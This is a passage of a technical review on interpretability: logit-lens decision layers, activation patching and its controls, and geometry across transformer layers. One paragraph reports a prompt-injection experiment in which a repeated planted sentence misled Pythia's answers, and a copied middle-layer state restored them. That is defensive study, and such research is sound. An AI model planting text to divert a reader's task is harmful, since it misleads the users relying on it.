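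Averages can also hide questions whose answers settle at other layers. Suppose that the answers to 60 of 100 questions settle at layer 18 and the other 40 settle at layers 20 to 29, four at each. The average would fall most steeply at layer 18 and then decline slowly, which would look like refinement of a decision already made even though 40 answers were still unsettled. A histogram of the layer at which each answer settles would show the difference, but Aravindan and Kejriwal report only averages and their spread.

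Gupta and colleagues describe a more gradual process. In their tuned-lens readouts, the valid answer letters become the top-ranked tokens within the first half of the network. On MMLU, the older test that MMLU-Pro extends, the leading letter then keeps changing in later layers. They also copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment task into an MMLU run on the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so beyond a transition layer. This suggests that the set of possible answers becomes fixed before the choice among them. However, their curves average ranks by letter, not by the option the model finally chose. Pythia is also an older base model whose MMLU answers are probably mostly guesses, so the late changes in its leading letter may not occur in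 stronger models.

### Other labels, more options and arithmetic

Aravindan and Kejriwal repeated the QASC test on Qwen and Llama with Roman and Arabic numerals as answer labels instead of letters. The layer stayed at 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was only 0.57 at the layer and 0.77 at the end, so even the model that looks settled gained 20 points after the layer. Qwen's results with Arabic numerals were similar to those with letters. In Llama, accuracy before the layer was 0.28 with letters and more than 0.40 with either kind of numeral.

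The number of options did not change the layer's position either. Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.32 before the layer to 0.78 at it with three options, from 0.31 to 0.70 with four, and from 0.22 to 0.64 with five. In each case, Llama again gained about 15 points in later layers.

To see whether the layer matters outside multiple choice, they gave Qwen school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset and decoded its layers as it wrote the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens of its answer. The token that ended up ranked first stabilised around layer 25, though less sharply than in the multiple-choice tests, and the lower-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern. They call this experiment preliminary. It is weak evidence for a general decision layer, because they already had layer 25 in mind when they read the plots and gave no numerical test. Layer 25 is also 69% of the way through Qwen, earlier than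 most tokens settled in five of the six models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*.

### Fine-tuning

The study's claim that training doesn't move the decision layer rests on LoRA fine-tuning. Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama at rank 32 for one pass over 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset, which is only about 125 to 156 updates at their batch size of 64. The hard decision layer stayed the same in seven of the eight model-dataset pairs. For Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 23 to layer 18.

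That move may reflect only a small change in the model, because when two layers produce falls of similar size, little is needed to swap which one is steepest. The way a model's prediction develops can also change a good deal while the steepest fall stays at the same layer.

In Llama, for example, fine-tuning raised final accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 0.80 to 0.86, while accuracy at layer 18 fell from 0.63 to 0.60. On MMLU-Pro, final accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65, while accuracy at layer 18 fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The drops amount to three and five questions and could be noise, but none of the improvement appears at layer 18. In Qwen, the improvement does appear at the earlier layer. On QASC, accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 at layer 25 and from 0.72 to 0.80 at the end. The same kind of training therefore seems to have helped the two models at different depths, a difference that the layer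 number doesn't show.

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the layer is intrinsic to the architecture and not an artifact of training. A short LoRA run can't establish that, because the fine-tuned model inherits almost everything from pretraining. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found evidence that training matters by testing checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo. The prompt contained the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), so the model only had to produce the matching letter. Olmo scored near chance after 80,000 training steps and near 100% after 100,000, with the same architecture throughout.

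The study includes no reinforcement learning run. All four models had already been post-trained, but they weren't compared with their base versions, so nobody can tell how post-training affected the decision layer. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas RLVR usually trains models that write out their reasoning first.

### Model size and pruning

As a share of total depth, the decision layer comes earlier in the larger models, at 56% in the 8B model, 63% in the 7B, 69% in the 4B and 80% in the 2B. Four models would fall in this order by chance once in 24 times. The models also come from four different developers, and the two smaller ones have more layers, so size isn't the only thing that varies.

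Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the important layers differ even between models of similar size. However, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* and found that intrinsic dimension tends to peak earlier in larger models. In most models, this peak roughly coincides with the first confident answers. The trend with size may be real, but a proper test would compare several sizes from one family using the same measure.

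Aravindan and Kejriwal also propose saving computation by removing the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 44% of the layers in Llama. They did not test a pruned model, but the logit lens at layer 18 gives the output of a Llama that stops there. Based on their table, accuracy on one-letter answers would likely fall from 0.80 to 0.63 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.59 to 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, though retraining might recover some of that. Qwen is a much better candidate, since with ordinary labels, removing its last 11 layers would lower its accuracy by at most 3 points. They warn that unusual formats need the final layers, as Qwen's result with Roman numerals shows.

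They also suggest that a large model cut at its hard decision layer may outperform a smaller model whose hard decision layer is deeper. Their data give little support for this, since Llama cut at that layer doesn't beat the complete Granite, which is a quarter of Llama's size, on any of the four datasets.

### From an option to its letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to pick an option and find its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced the term "multiple choice symbol binding" for the ability to match options to letters, and tests it by checking whether a model's answer stays the same when the options change order. A model can be better at picking an option than at giving its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU. The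 7B version scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70B version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

In the 70B model, Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads that attend from the last position to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The heads seem to identify that letter partly through a feature that represents "the Nth item in a list". When the labels were random letters, this explanation only partly accounted for the heads' behavior.

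The abrupt change at the hard decision layer could therefore mark the point where the model starts to represent the letter of an option it has already chosen. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, report evidence for this sequence in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify the winning option from the state at the line break after the last option, and from the states at the "Answer: (" that follows. Then they shuffled the letters without retraining the probes. At the line break, the probes still identified the winner's position in the list in the middle layers, but not its new letter. Near the final bracket, the letter became readable in late layers and the position became harder to read.

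If the models that Aravindan and Kejriwal studied work the same way, a readout at the last position alone misses the first stage. But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use in that form. Wong and colleagues took the part of the state that the probes read and copied it from one run into another. The output barely changed when they did this at the line break, but changed strongly when they did it at the final bracket. They also copied a single direction that indicates whether an option is correct, at the line breaks after individual options. When they matched the options by letter, this recovered 75 to 87% of the original answer's lost logit in Llama and 38 to 45% in Qwen. Matching by content recovered almost nothing, which fits less well with a first stage that ignores letters.

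The letter may also take several layers to show up in a readout. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, on the same questions with the options in different orders, and copied the last-position state from one run into the other. Layer 24 was the key layer for which letter the model produced, but the letter's logit-lens readout increased most at layers 26 and 29. They caution that, because of this delay, an answer's absence from early logit-lens readouts is uninformative. The hard decision layer may also come somewhat after the layer where the model makes the choice.

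When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. A small Qwen 2.5 model did the same, switching at layer 23 of 28. They suggest that layer 24 in Olmo encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position. A similar delay could explain why, with Roman numerals, Qwen3 4B gained so much accuracy after its hard decision layer, though nobody has tested this.

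An answer letter that can be read from a layer may not reflect a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as it works through multiple-choice questions. In 432 cases, the model was about to mention an option it would not finally choose and had not yet mentioned its final answer. In these cases, a trained readout at layer 21 of 28 recovered the letter about to appear 79% of the time, but the final answer only 30%. Aravindan and Kejriwal's prompt requires the letter immediately, so the next token is also the final answer, and the jump in rank could reflect either deciding on an answer or preparing to write a letter.

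## Replacing internal states to find where the output is determined

As the Eiffel Tower example showed, the answer decoded from a state may not be the one the state produces. A more direct test replaces a state with one from another prompt and checks whether the output changes to the other prompt's answer. The causal threshold layer is the layer from which this happens onward.

### How activation patching works

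Activation patching needs two prompts that differ slightly and lead to different answers: a donor, which supplies a state, and a recipient, which takes it. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave the 34-layer chat model Gemma-3-4B-it five examples of countries with their capitals, followed by one more country. For Russia the model answers "Moscow", and for Japan it answers "Tokyo". With Japan as the donor, the procedure is:

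1. Run the model on the Japan prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the Russia prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the Russia prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the saved state from the same place. The remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with the first two, then repeat for other layers and positions.

Lincroft and colleagues count three forward passes for one such test. Testing all 34 layers at one position takes 36 passes, because the first two are reused for every layer.

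Studies report either how often the answer flips or how far the margin between the two answers moves:

m = logit(Tokyo) − logit(Moscow)

transfer = ( m(patched) − m(recipient) ) / ( m(donor) − m(recipient) )

A transfer of 0 means that the patch left the margin unchanged, and 1 means that it moved the margin all the way to the donor's. Suppose the margin is −6 in the Russia run and +6 in the Japan run, and a patch at layer 18 gives −3 while a patch at layer 19 gives +1. At layer 18 the transfer is 0.25 and the model still answers "Moscow". At layer 19 the transfer is 0.58 and the answer flips. Moving the patch from layer 18 to layer 19 changes the margin by only a third of the distance between the two runs, even though the flip makes the change look abrupt.

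A positive result is evidence only about what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that changing the Colosseum to the Louvre helps find the states that deal with the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian helps find those that represent the language. Similarly, a pair of prompts about Russia and Japan can't show where the model works out that it should name a capital, because the answer to both is a capital.

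The direction of the copy also matters. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state is necessary for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, repairing one restores that answer, but corrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

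Something like this may happen near the threshold. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) compared questions that multimodal models, which take images as well as text, answered correctly with matched versions that they got wrong. Inserting the last-position state from a correctly answered question into its matched version repaired all the wrong answers from about 60% of depth, on average across models. The reverse replacement began to spoil right answers only at about 64%. If the same gap exists within a single model, either the last position alone or the rest of the prompt alone is enough for the right answer between those depths.

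### Controls

Any large disturbance might change the answer, so researchers also insert a random vector with the same norm (length) as the donor's state. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares such a vector with a state from a prompt that differs in a single name. This separates the effect of disrupting the original state from the effect of the new state's content.

Two other controls check the procedure itself. The first replaces a state with its own value from the same prompt, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the code has a bug. The second shuffles the states across positions to test whether the effect depends on matching each state to its position.

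The random-vector control is easy to pass if a study counts only flips to the donor's answer. A random vector contains no information about Tokyo, so it will almost never make the model choose "Tokyo" from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. It is more informative to count how often the random vector changes the answer at all. A state from a third prompt is a harder control, since a state from a prompt about France should produce "Paris".

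### What happens in any transformer

Part of the result follows from the architecture. The next token's logits depend only on the last position's final state, as *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) also explains, so swapping that state after the last layer must give exactly the donor's answer. Before layer 1, the state represents only the last token and, in some models, its position. If the prompts have the same length and end in the same token, the swap replaces a vector with an identical one and changes nothing. The transfer must therefore go from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, even in a model with random weights, and only the depth and sharpness of the transition are empirical findings.

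The result is also guaranteed if an experimenter replaces the states at all positions after some layer. Every later layer then receives exactly what it received in the donor run, so the model gives the donor's answer whichever layer is chosen. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls such patches uninformative for this reason and patches a single position instead.

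*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a less obvious case. It considers two prompts that differ only at certain positions. While the model runs on one prompt, the keys and values at those positions, which are the vectors attention uses to select and copy information, are replaced at every layer with those from the other prompt's run, the donor run. All other positions start with the same states as in the donor run. If their states match the donor's before a layer, they also match after it, because the information they receive from the replaced positions is the donor's too. By induction, the last position ends with the donor's answer. The proof doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, and a reviewer confirmed the result on random transformers.

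### A threshold at about two thirds of depth

Angel Pena's self-published *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment* (2026) makes the most general claim about where the transition falls. According to its abstract, replacing internal states in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B has a negligible effect until a threshold at 62 to 71% of the model's depth, after which outputs flip immediately, with a large transfer of margin. The transition doesn't appear with random vectors of equal norm, the prompt's own states or shuffled positions. In Gemma and Qwen, it is also stable across random seeds and patch strengths.

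Pena uses this result to explain why probes show representations changing gradually with depth, while patching shows an abrupt change in behaviour. In Pena's account, both findings are right because the methods measure different things. That is plausible, but a yes-or-no output can flip abruptly even when its cause changes smoothly, as the margin example shows. A large transfer of margin would be better evidence of an abrupt change, but the abstract gives no figure for it.

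The abstract also omits the prompts, the number of pairs and the position of the swaps, although an effect that appears only in later layers is consistent with swapping at the last position. The agreement between models can only be measured coarsely, since one layer is 8% of GPT-2 Small's depth. The listed controls don't include an untrained model, which would show how sharp a transition to expect without any learned decision.

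Pena posted the study on Zenodo, which doesn't peer-review its deposits, and the record lists no journal or conference. A second version, from March 2026, has the same abstract under a new title, *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), and Zenodo lists it as a patent. The study is weak evidence for a general law about transformers, and Pena's separate claim that reinforcement learning doesn't move the commitment layer needs its own evidence.

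Other studies have found sharp transitions, but not always at two thirds of depth. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) tested the base version of Llama 3 8B on sums such as 271 + 152, whose result fits in one token. Swapping the last position's state never transferred the donor's sum at any layer up to 16, and always did from layer 17 of 32 (53% of depth). In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found the change at layer 25 of 34 (74%) for questions about the capital of the state or country containing a city. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found that the donor's answer replaced the original answer only at about layer 27 of 32 (84%) for questions about a short story. These studies use different models, tasks and criteria, so the comparison is rough, but it makes it unlikely that all predictions become fixed at the same depth.

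### The last position can carry a question before an answer

Variengien and Winsor's experiment also shows that the output can change more than once as the swap at a single position moves to later layers. Their donor and recipient prompts had different stories and could have different questions. Suppose the donor has a story set in Valencia and a question about the city, while the recipient has a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character. In Pythia-2.8b, a swap before layer 13 leaves the answer "Bob", and a swap after layer 27 gives "Valencia". A swap at layer 15 or 16 gives "Paris", the right answer to the donor's question about the recipient's story. With swaps at these two layers, the model was as accurate as it is on ordinary questions.

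The last position first represents what to look for, and later layers retrieve it from the story. Variengien and Winsor found the same intermediate stage in 98 of 106 pairings of a model with a retrieval task, across 18 models, using a threshold of 70% of the model's normal probability for the right answer. This stage appeared to span the same layers in base and fine-tuned Falcon models.

If both prompts had asked for the city, a swap at layer 16 would have left the answer unchanged. A study with only such pairs would show no effect, even though the state at that layer already determined which question the model answered. Depending on the prompts, the threshold Pena reports could hide a stage like this.

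The multiple-choice experiments in the previous section suggested a similar sequence, in which the model picks an option and then finds its letter. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) swapped internal states at a single colon in the prompt of a vision-language model and found two transitions. Swaps at layers 23 to 29 moved what the paper calls a pointer, in 79% of cases at the best layer. Swaps from layer 30 onward copied the donor's letter itself.

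### The handoff between positions

Swaps at the word that determines the answer have the opposite pattern. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state at "Russia" with the corresponding state from the Japan prompt, the model answered "Tokyo" for swaps up to layer 21 and "Moscow" from layer 22. By layer 22, attention had already copied the relevant information from the country to later positions, so replacing the country's state no longer changed the answer. This transition, which they call the handoff, therefore doesn't show that the prediction became fixed at layer 22.

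Swapping internal states at either earlier positions or the last position can show the layer at which the information that determines the answer moves to the last position. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, copying the internal state at the city's name from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24. Copying the internal state at the last position changed it from layer 25 onward. In Yan's addition task, swapping the internal states at all positions except the last transferred the donor prompt's sum about 99% of the time up to layer 16, and almost never after that.

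The handoff can also be gradual, with a model moving the information it needs over several layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) had a model choose between options with names and descriptions, swapped the names, and then restored the original states at those names. Restoring them recovered 0.90 of the original margin at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24.

Replacing an internal state can change the output by transferring an input to the calculation rather than a finished answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama adds a number of days to a weekday. The number reaches the last position at layer 15, while the starting day still matters at its own position until layers 15 to 17. The result appears at the last position at about layer 18. Replacing the last position's state at layer 15 with one from another prompt changed the number but kept the original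 starting day 81% of the time. The model therefore seems to do the addition at the last position rather than copy a result computed elsewhere.

The Dallas question shows that such a threshold can come well before the settling layer. Zahedi and colleagues decoded states with the Jacobian lens, a readout that accounts for the average effect of later layers. At layer 25, where copying the last position's state began to change the answer, the lens's top word was "Texas". It was "Dallas" from layer 26 to layer 30 and became "Austin" only at layer 31. The state at layer 25 already contained enough for the later layers to produce "Austin", but not yet in a form that the lens ranked first.

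They also replaced only the part of the last position's internal state that the lens associates with the original US state ("Texas" for Dallas), using the corresponding part for another US state. The model then gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of the US pairs, compared with 92% when they made the same replacement at the city's name. The word "Texas" was readable in both places, but the answer depended on it mainly at the city's name. A last-position threshold therefore marks where enough information for the answer has arrived, but it doesn't identify which part of the internal state matters or when the answer was determined.

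### The claim that early commitments can't be reversed

A 2026 preprint makes the stronger claim that Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) commit early, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it. It calls this pattern "prolepsis".

In the main experiments, the models had to complete rhyming verses. Six ways of steering the residual stream toward a chosen rhyme failed. One was activation patching, which lowered the natural top word's logit by 9.7 but never produced the target word. If the donor prompt led to the target word, swapping in its last-position state after the final layer would necessarily produce that word, so the failure must depend on the donor prompts or on where the swap was made.

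An experiment with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that breaks the computation of the MLPs into many features, was more successful. It suppressed features for the natural rhyme, such as words ending in "-out", and injected a feature for another word at each position in turn. In Gemma, the injection had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt in 95 of 136 combinations. In one of the best cases, the probability of "around" reached 0.48. But in 98 combinations, the injected word's probability stayed below one in a million even at its best position, so most of these peaks have no practical effect on the output.

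The author intended to replicate a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who located rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break before the new line. A correction in July 2026 narrowed the claim. The small models show a single peak of similar shape, but at the last prompt token, where they predict the rhyming word. An injection there can raise the word's score directly, so the result is not evidence that the models had planned the word in advance.

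To find what carries the decision, the author measured how the injection changed the attention heads. In Gemma, one head in layer 21 changed most, with its attention to the supposed planning position falling from 0.32 to 0.27 on one prompt. In Llama, a different head changed most on each of five prompts. A change in attention shows that a head responds to the injection, but not that it carries the decision. Replacing the head's output would be a better test.

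To test reversal directly, the author injected "around" into Gemma from layer 22, which gave the word a probability of 0.457, then added a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose to 0.509, and that of "back" reached only about one in 70,000. The author takes this as evidence that the commitment is irrevocable, and also notes that the layer-21 head didn't respond to the correction, but it couldn't have, because layer 21 runs before layer 23. The low probability of "back" is more relevant, but the author reports no control showing that this feature can produce "back" when injected only in those three layers, so the injection may have been too weak.

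By contrast, another result in the preprint suggests that late layers often replace a rhyme the model would otherwise have produced, though the sample is tiny. With all its layers, Gemma rhymed in 2 of 10 trials, because it usually produced a formatting token instead. Without the last two layers, it rhymed in 8 of 10.

The preprint's factual recall experiment replaced the states at the subject of each of 89 prompts in Llama, four layers at a time. Replacements in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions and replacements in the last four changed none, from which the preprint infers that the fact is irrevocable by layer 12. The handoff explains this equally well, because once attention has copied the information elsewhere, changing the subject's state has no effect, even if a change at the last position would still alter the answer. The preprint also concedes that the lack of reversals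 could be a general property of residual streams rather than an effect of particular heads.

### What would show irreversibility

A successful swap at the last position is some evidence that the prediction is stable. Suppose a state copied from the Japan prompt at layer 26 makes the model answer "Tokyo" in the Russia run. The later layers could still attend to the states of the Russia prompt, but they didn't restore "Moscow". A logit-lens readout of the Japan run alone wouldn't show that. Still, the Russia prompt contains no evidence against Tokyo in particular, and it is only one alternative context.

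Removing attention gives stronger evidence, because without it the last position can't receive any more information from the prompt. Yan set attention output to zero from a given layer onward. Starting at layer 18 kept at least 99.9% of previously correct sums correct, while starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to almost zero. (The paper's text describes attention as unnecessary from layer 17, but the results table contradicts this.) The two tests are consistent if attention in layer 17 brings the last necessary information to the last position.

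This shows that later attention wasn't necessary for those sums, but it might still change an answer when the prompt contains a reason to do so. The result also varies by task. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that models without attention in their top layers could often still recall capitals or answer from a passage, but that their accuracy on mathematics exercises fell to chance, so Yan's one-token sums may be an unusually easy case.

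Editing the state can still change an answer after it has reached the last position. Yan took the average difference between last-position states for results with different digits and used it to edit individual digits after layer 17. To change 423 to 453, for example, the edit subtracts the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adds the one for 5. These edits often worked if the directions came from sums with the same neighbouring digit, or if Yan first rotated them to match that digit. The later layers then converted the edited state into the new sum.

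However, changing a prediction by editing a state is weak evidence of where the output is determined, because a large enough edit will change almost any prediction at any layer. For example, Zahedi and colleagues could make Gemma produce a chosen word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onward by adding the word's unembedding direction, scaled to the length of the existing state, to the state at the last position. Experiments therefore need to limit the size of the edit.

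Later layers may also repair damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when an experimenter removes another head, and cite a study in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. An answer can therefore survive a disturbance without being fixed in the state, because later layers compensate for the disturbance.

A better test would hold a last-position state s fixed after layer l and vary the rest of the prompt:

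for every context c in C: answer( s at layer l, context c ) = a

Here a is the answer that s normally produces, and C is a stated set of contexts. The set should include prompts designed to change the model's answer, such as false statements or instructions to say something else. Experimenters should search for effective prompts instead of relying on a few examples, and confirm that these prompts change the answer when the swap is made at an earlier layer. The prompts should also have the same length, so that the state stays at the same position. A single context in which the answer changes would disprove irreversibility over C, but finding none would establish it only for the contexts tested.

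Variengien and Winsor came close to this test while looking for a defence against prompt injection, in which text inside a document diverts a model from its task. They asked Pythia-12b questions about stories and added to each story a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that named the wrong city. Accuracy fell to 15.5%. They then copied a middle-layer state at the last position from one trusted prompt into each of these runs, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. The later layers could still attend to the misleading text, but it rarely diverted the model, so the copied state had largely fixed which question the model would answer. The answer itself still came from the story in each run. Repeating the experiment with states from later layers, and with misleading text written to counter the answer to the trusted prompt, would test whether the answer becomes equally hard to change.

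## What later layers change after the top answer has settled

A model's top answer can stay the same over many layers while its internal states keep changing. The most direct test of this used TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table rather than processing text. Given some rows with known labels and some without, it predicts the missing labels without any training on that table. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu et al., 2026) applied the model's own output step after each of the 24 layers in its main stack, numbered 0 to 23, to get a predicted class, much as the logit lens does for words.

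### Settled classes, moving states

They sorted 105,801 test rows from 272 datasets by how the predicted class developed:

| Predicted class | Share of rows |
|---|---|
| Final class at layer 9, at most one change in the whole stack | 72.2% |
| Final class at layer 9, two or more changes | 15.8% |
| Final class at layer 13 but not at layer 9 | 5.3% |
| Same class at layers 9 and 13, different final class | 5.8% |
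| Three different classes at layers 9, 13 and 23 | 1.0% |

Gong and colleagues call the first group early-stable. A row in this group can change once, but not after layer 9, because a later change would put it in a different class. Some rows in the second group may also have finished changing by layer 9, so the share settled by then is between 72% and 88%.

To see what changes after the top answer settles, they took the 60 datasets with the highest share of early-stable rows and kept only those 23,737 rows. At each layer, they counted how many perpendicular directions account for 90% of the variance among the rows' states. The average rose from 22.8 at layer 9 to 28.0 at layer 20, then fell by about half to 13.3 at layer 23. No row changed class across these layers.

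About 69% of the states' total layer-to-layer movement also came after layer 9, and 44% came in the last six of the 23 steps. This is weaker evidence than the drop in dimension, because Gong and colleagues didn't correct the distances for the length of the states. If states grow longer with depth, they will cover more distance in late layers even if nothing else about them changes. The drop in dimension was nearly as large on six datasets after the researchers scaled every state to the same length.

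The last layers seem mainly to separate the classes. For each of 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues averaged the states of the labelled rows in each class and measured the cosine similarity of each unlabelled row to these averages. The gap in similarity between the closest and second-closest classes grew from 0.147 at layer 20 to 0.247 at layer 23. It tended to grow more in datasets where the dimension fell more (a rank correlation of 0.51). Yet a small network trained to predict the class from the states gained only 0.45 percentage points in accuracy between layers 17 and 23, which is within the margin of error. So the last layers probably enlarge a distinction that the states already contain, without adding much information about the class.

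### Why a language model may differ

TabPFN-3 often has only a few classes to choose from, so an early guess has a good chance of matching the final one. If most rows in a table belong to one class, a model that guesses this class from the start will seem to settle early even though it hasn't worked anything out. The data show some sign of this. Predictions settle later on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation falls to 0.36 when difficulty is measured by how much the model improves on always guessing the most common class. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and in most of the models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, tokens tended to settle late.

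TabPFN-3 and language models also differ in their output steps. TabPFN-3 compares an unlabelled row with labelled rows at the same layer, so both sides of the comparison change together, whereas a language model compares its state with the fixed token vectors of the unembedding. The language model's state at one position also supplies information to later positions, so it may change for reasons unrelated to the next token.

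The tabular result therefore shows that the geometry can keep changing after the answer is fixed in one trained transformer. Separate evidence is needed to establish how common this is in language models.

### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Counting perpendicular directions overstates the dimension of a curved cloud. Points on a circle vary in two perpendicular directions, but one number, the angle, identifies each point, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

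One way to estimate intrinsic dimension uses only the distances from each state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r1 and r2. Mechanistic Validity's *E07 — Intrinsic Dimension*, a reference page on interpretability methods, credits the method to Facco and colleagues (2017) and its use on the layers of neural networks to Ansuini and colleagues (2019). It starts from the ratio

μ = r2 / r1

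Suppose the states are spread evenly, at least out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius r2. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r2/x is (1/x) to the power d. In other words,

P( μ > x ) = x^(−d)

It follows that the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/d, which gives a simple estimate from N states:

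d ≈ N / ( ln μ(1) + ln μ(2) + … + ln μ(N) )

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% further away, because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. If the logarithms of these distance ratios average 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10. With few states, neighbours are far apart and the assumption that they are evenly spread becomes doubtful, so estimates from different sample sizes may not be comparable.

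### Dimension and decisions in language models

Joshi and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension at every layer of 28 open models while the models answered multiple-choice questions. Several estimators showed the same pattern, with dimension low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again towards the end. They also measured accuracy at each layer, and they interpret the later drop in dimension as the models converging on states that reflect the decision.

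The low starting dimension may be partly an artefact of the prompts. If every prompt ends in the same token, as multiple-choice prompts usually do, the last-position states are identical before layer 1 apart from any information about position. Their dimension therefore has to start near zero, and it can rise only when attention brings in information from the questions. The prompt format doesn't guarantee the compression at the end, which makes sense in a task with only a few possible answers.

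It is harder to link the peak in dimension to the model's decisions. The tabular model could already separate the classes fairly well at layer 2, but its dimension peaked around layer 20, so a peak doesn't mark the start of useful predictions in every transformer. The shape of the curve also depends on the measure and the text. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) used 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop and measured how evenly the variance of the states at that last token was spread over directions. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this measure rose and fell within the early layers and then stayed fairly stable. At positions where the tokens differed between passages, the curves were broader and often had several peaks.

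Any such measure is also limited as evidence of commitment, because dimension is a property of a cloud of states from many prompts, not of a single prediction. Rotating the whole cloud would leave its dimension unchanged but could change the top token for every prompt, because the unembedding doesn't rotate with it.

Even so, a geometric measure that located the causal threshold could replace a long series of swaps. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most*, the second version of Pena's study, claims in its full title that such a prediction is possible "before running any intervention sweep". A change in local dimension, the dimension estimated around individual states, would be a natural candidate for the predictor. But the abstract describes only the swaps, and it neither names a predictor nor gives an error for its predictions. Any predictor would also have to beat always guessing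 two thirds of depth, which would never be off by more than about five percentage points because Pena's thresholds all lie between 62 and 71%.

In the experiments in *Less Is More*, a drop in mean local dimension during training tended to accompany and predict later gains in performance. This gives some reason to take local dimension seriously, but it doesn't show that the measure can locate a threshold across layers within one forward pass.

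### Refinement in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked more closely at what each layer does, mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and on ten school arithmetic problems. They first measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the state it is added to:

relative contribution = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

Each layer's relative contribution to the state stayed roughly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected. If each layer added a vector of the same length in a random direction, the state's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers, and the relative contribution would fall from about 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50. That decline is too gradual to explain the sharp drop.

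The additions changed direction at the same depth. In much of the first half of the layers, they pointed partly against the existing state, removing some of it, while in the second half they mostly reinforced it.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers after it added, but it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore seem to make largely independent corrections that each matter. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later positions, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This fits the handoff seen in swapping experiments.

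The logit lens results were consistent with the skipping experiments. Around the middle of the network, the lens's distribution began to approach the final one, and its top five tokens began to match the final five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities of the current token. The skipping experiments are the better evidence, because any readout has to converge on the final prediction eventually. The sample of ten problems is small, though Csordás and colleagues report similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

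Earlier work by Lad and colleagues also supports the division into stages. According to Haim and McNamee, it used attention patterns, single neurons and the removal of layers to separate early layers that process the input from later ones that form the prediction. Csordás and colleagues place the boundary at about half of the model's depth, while Haim and McNamee place it at about two thirds. The two studies used different tests and models, so there is no reason to expect one exact boundary.

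### Whether the late layers are wasted

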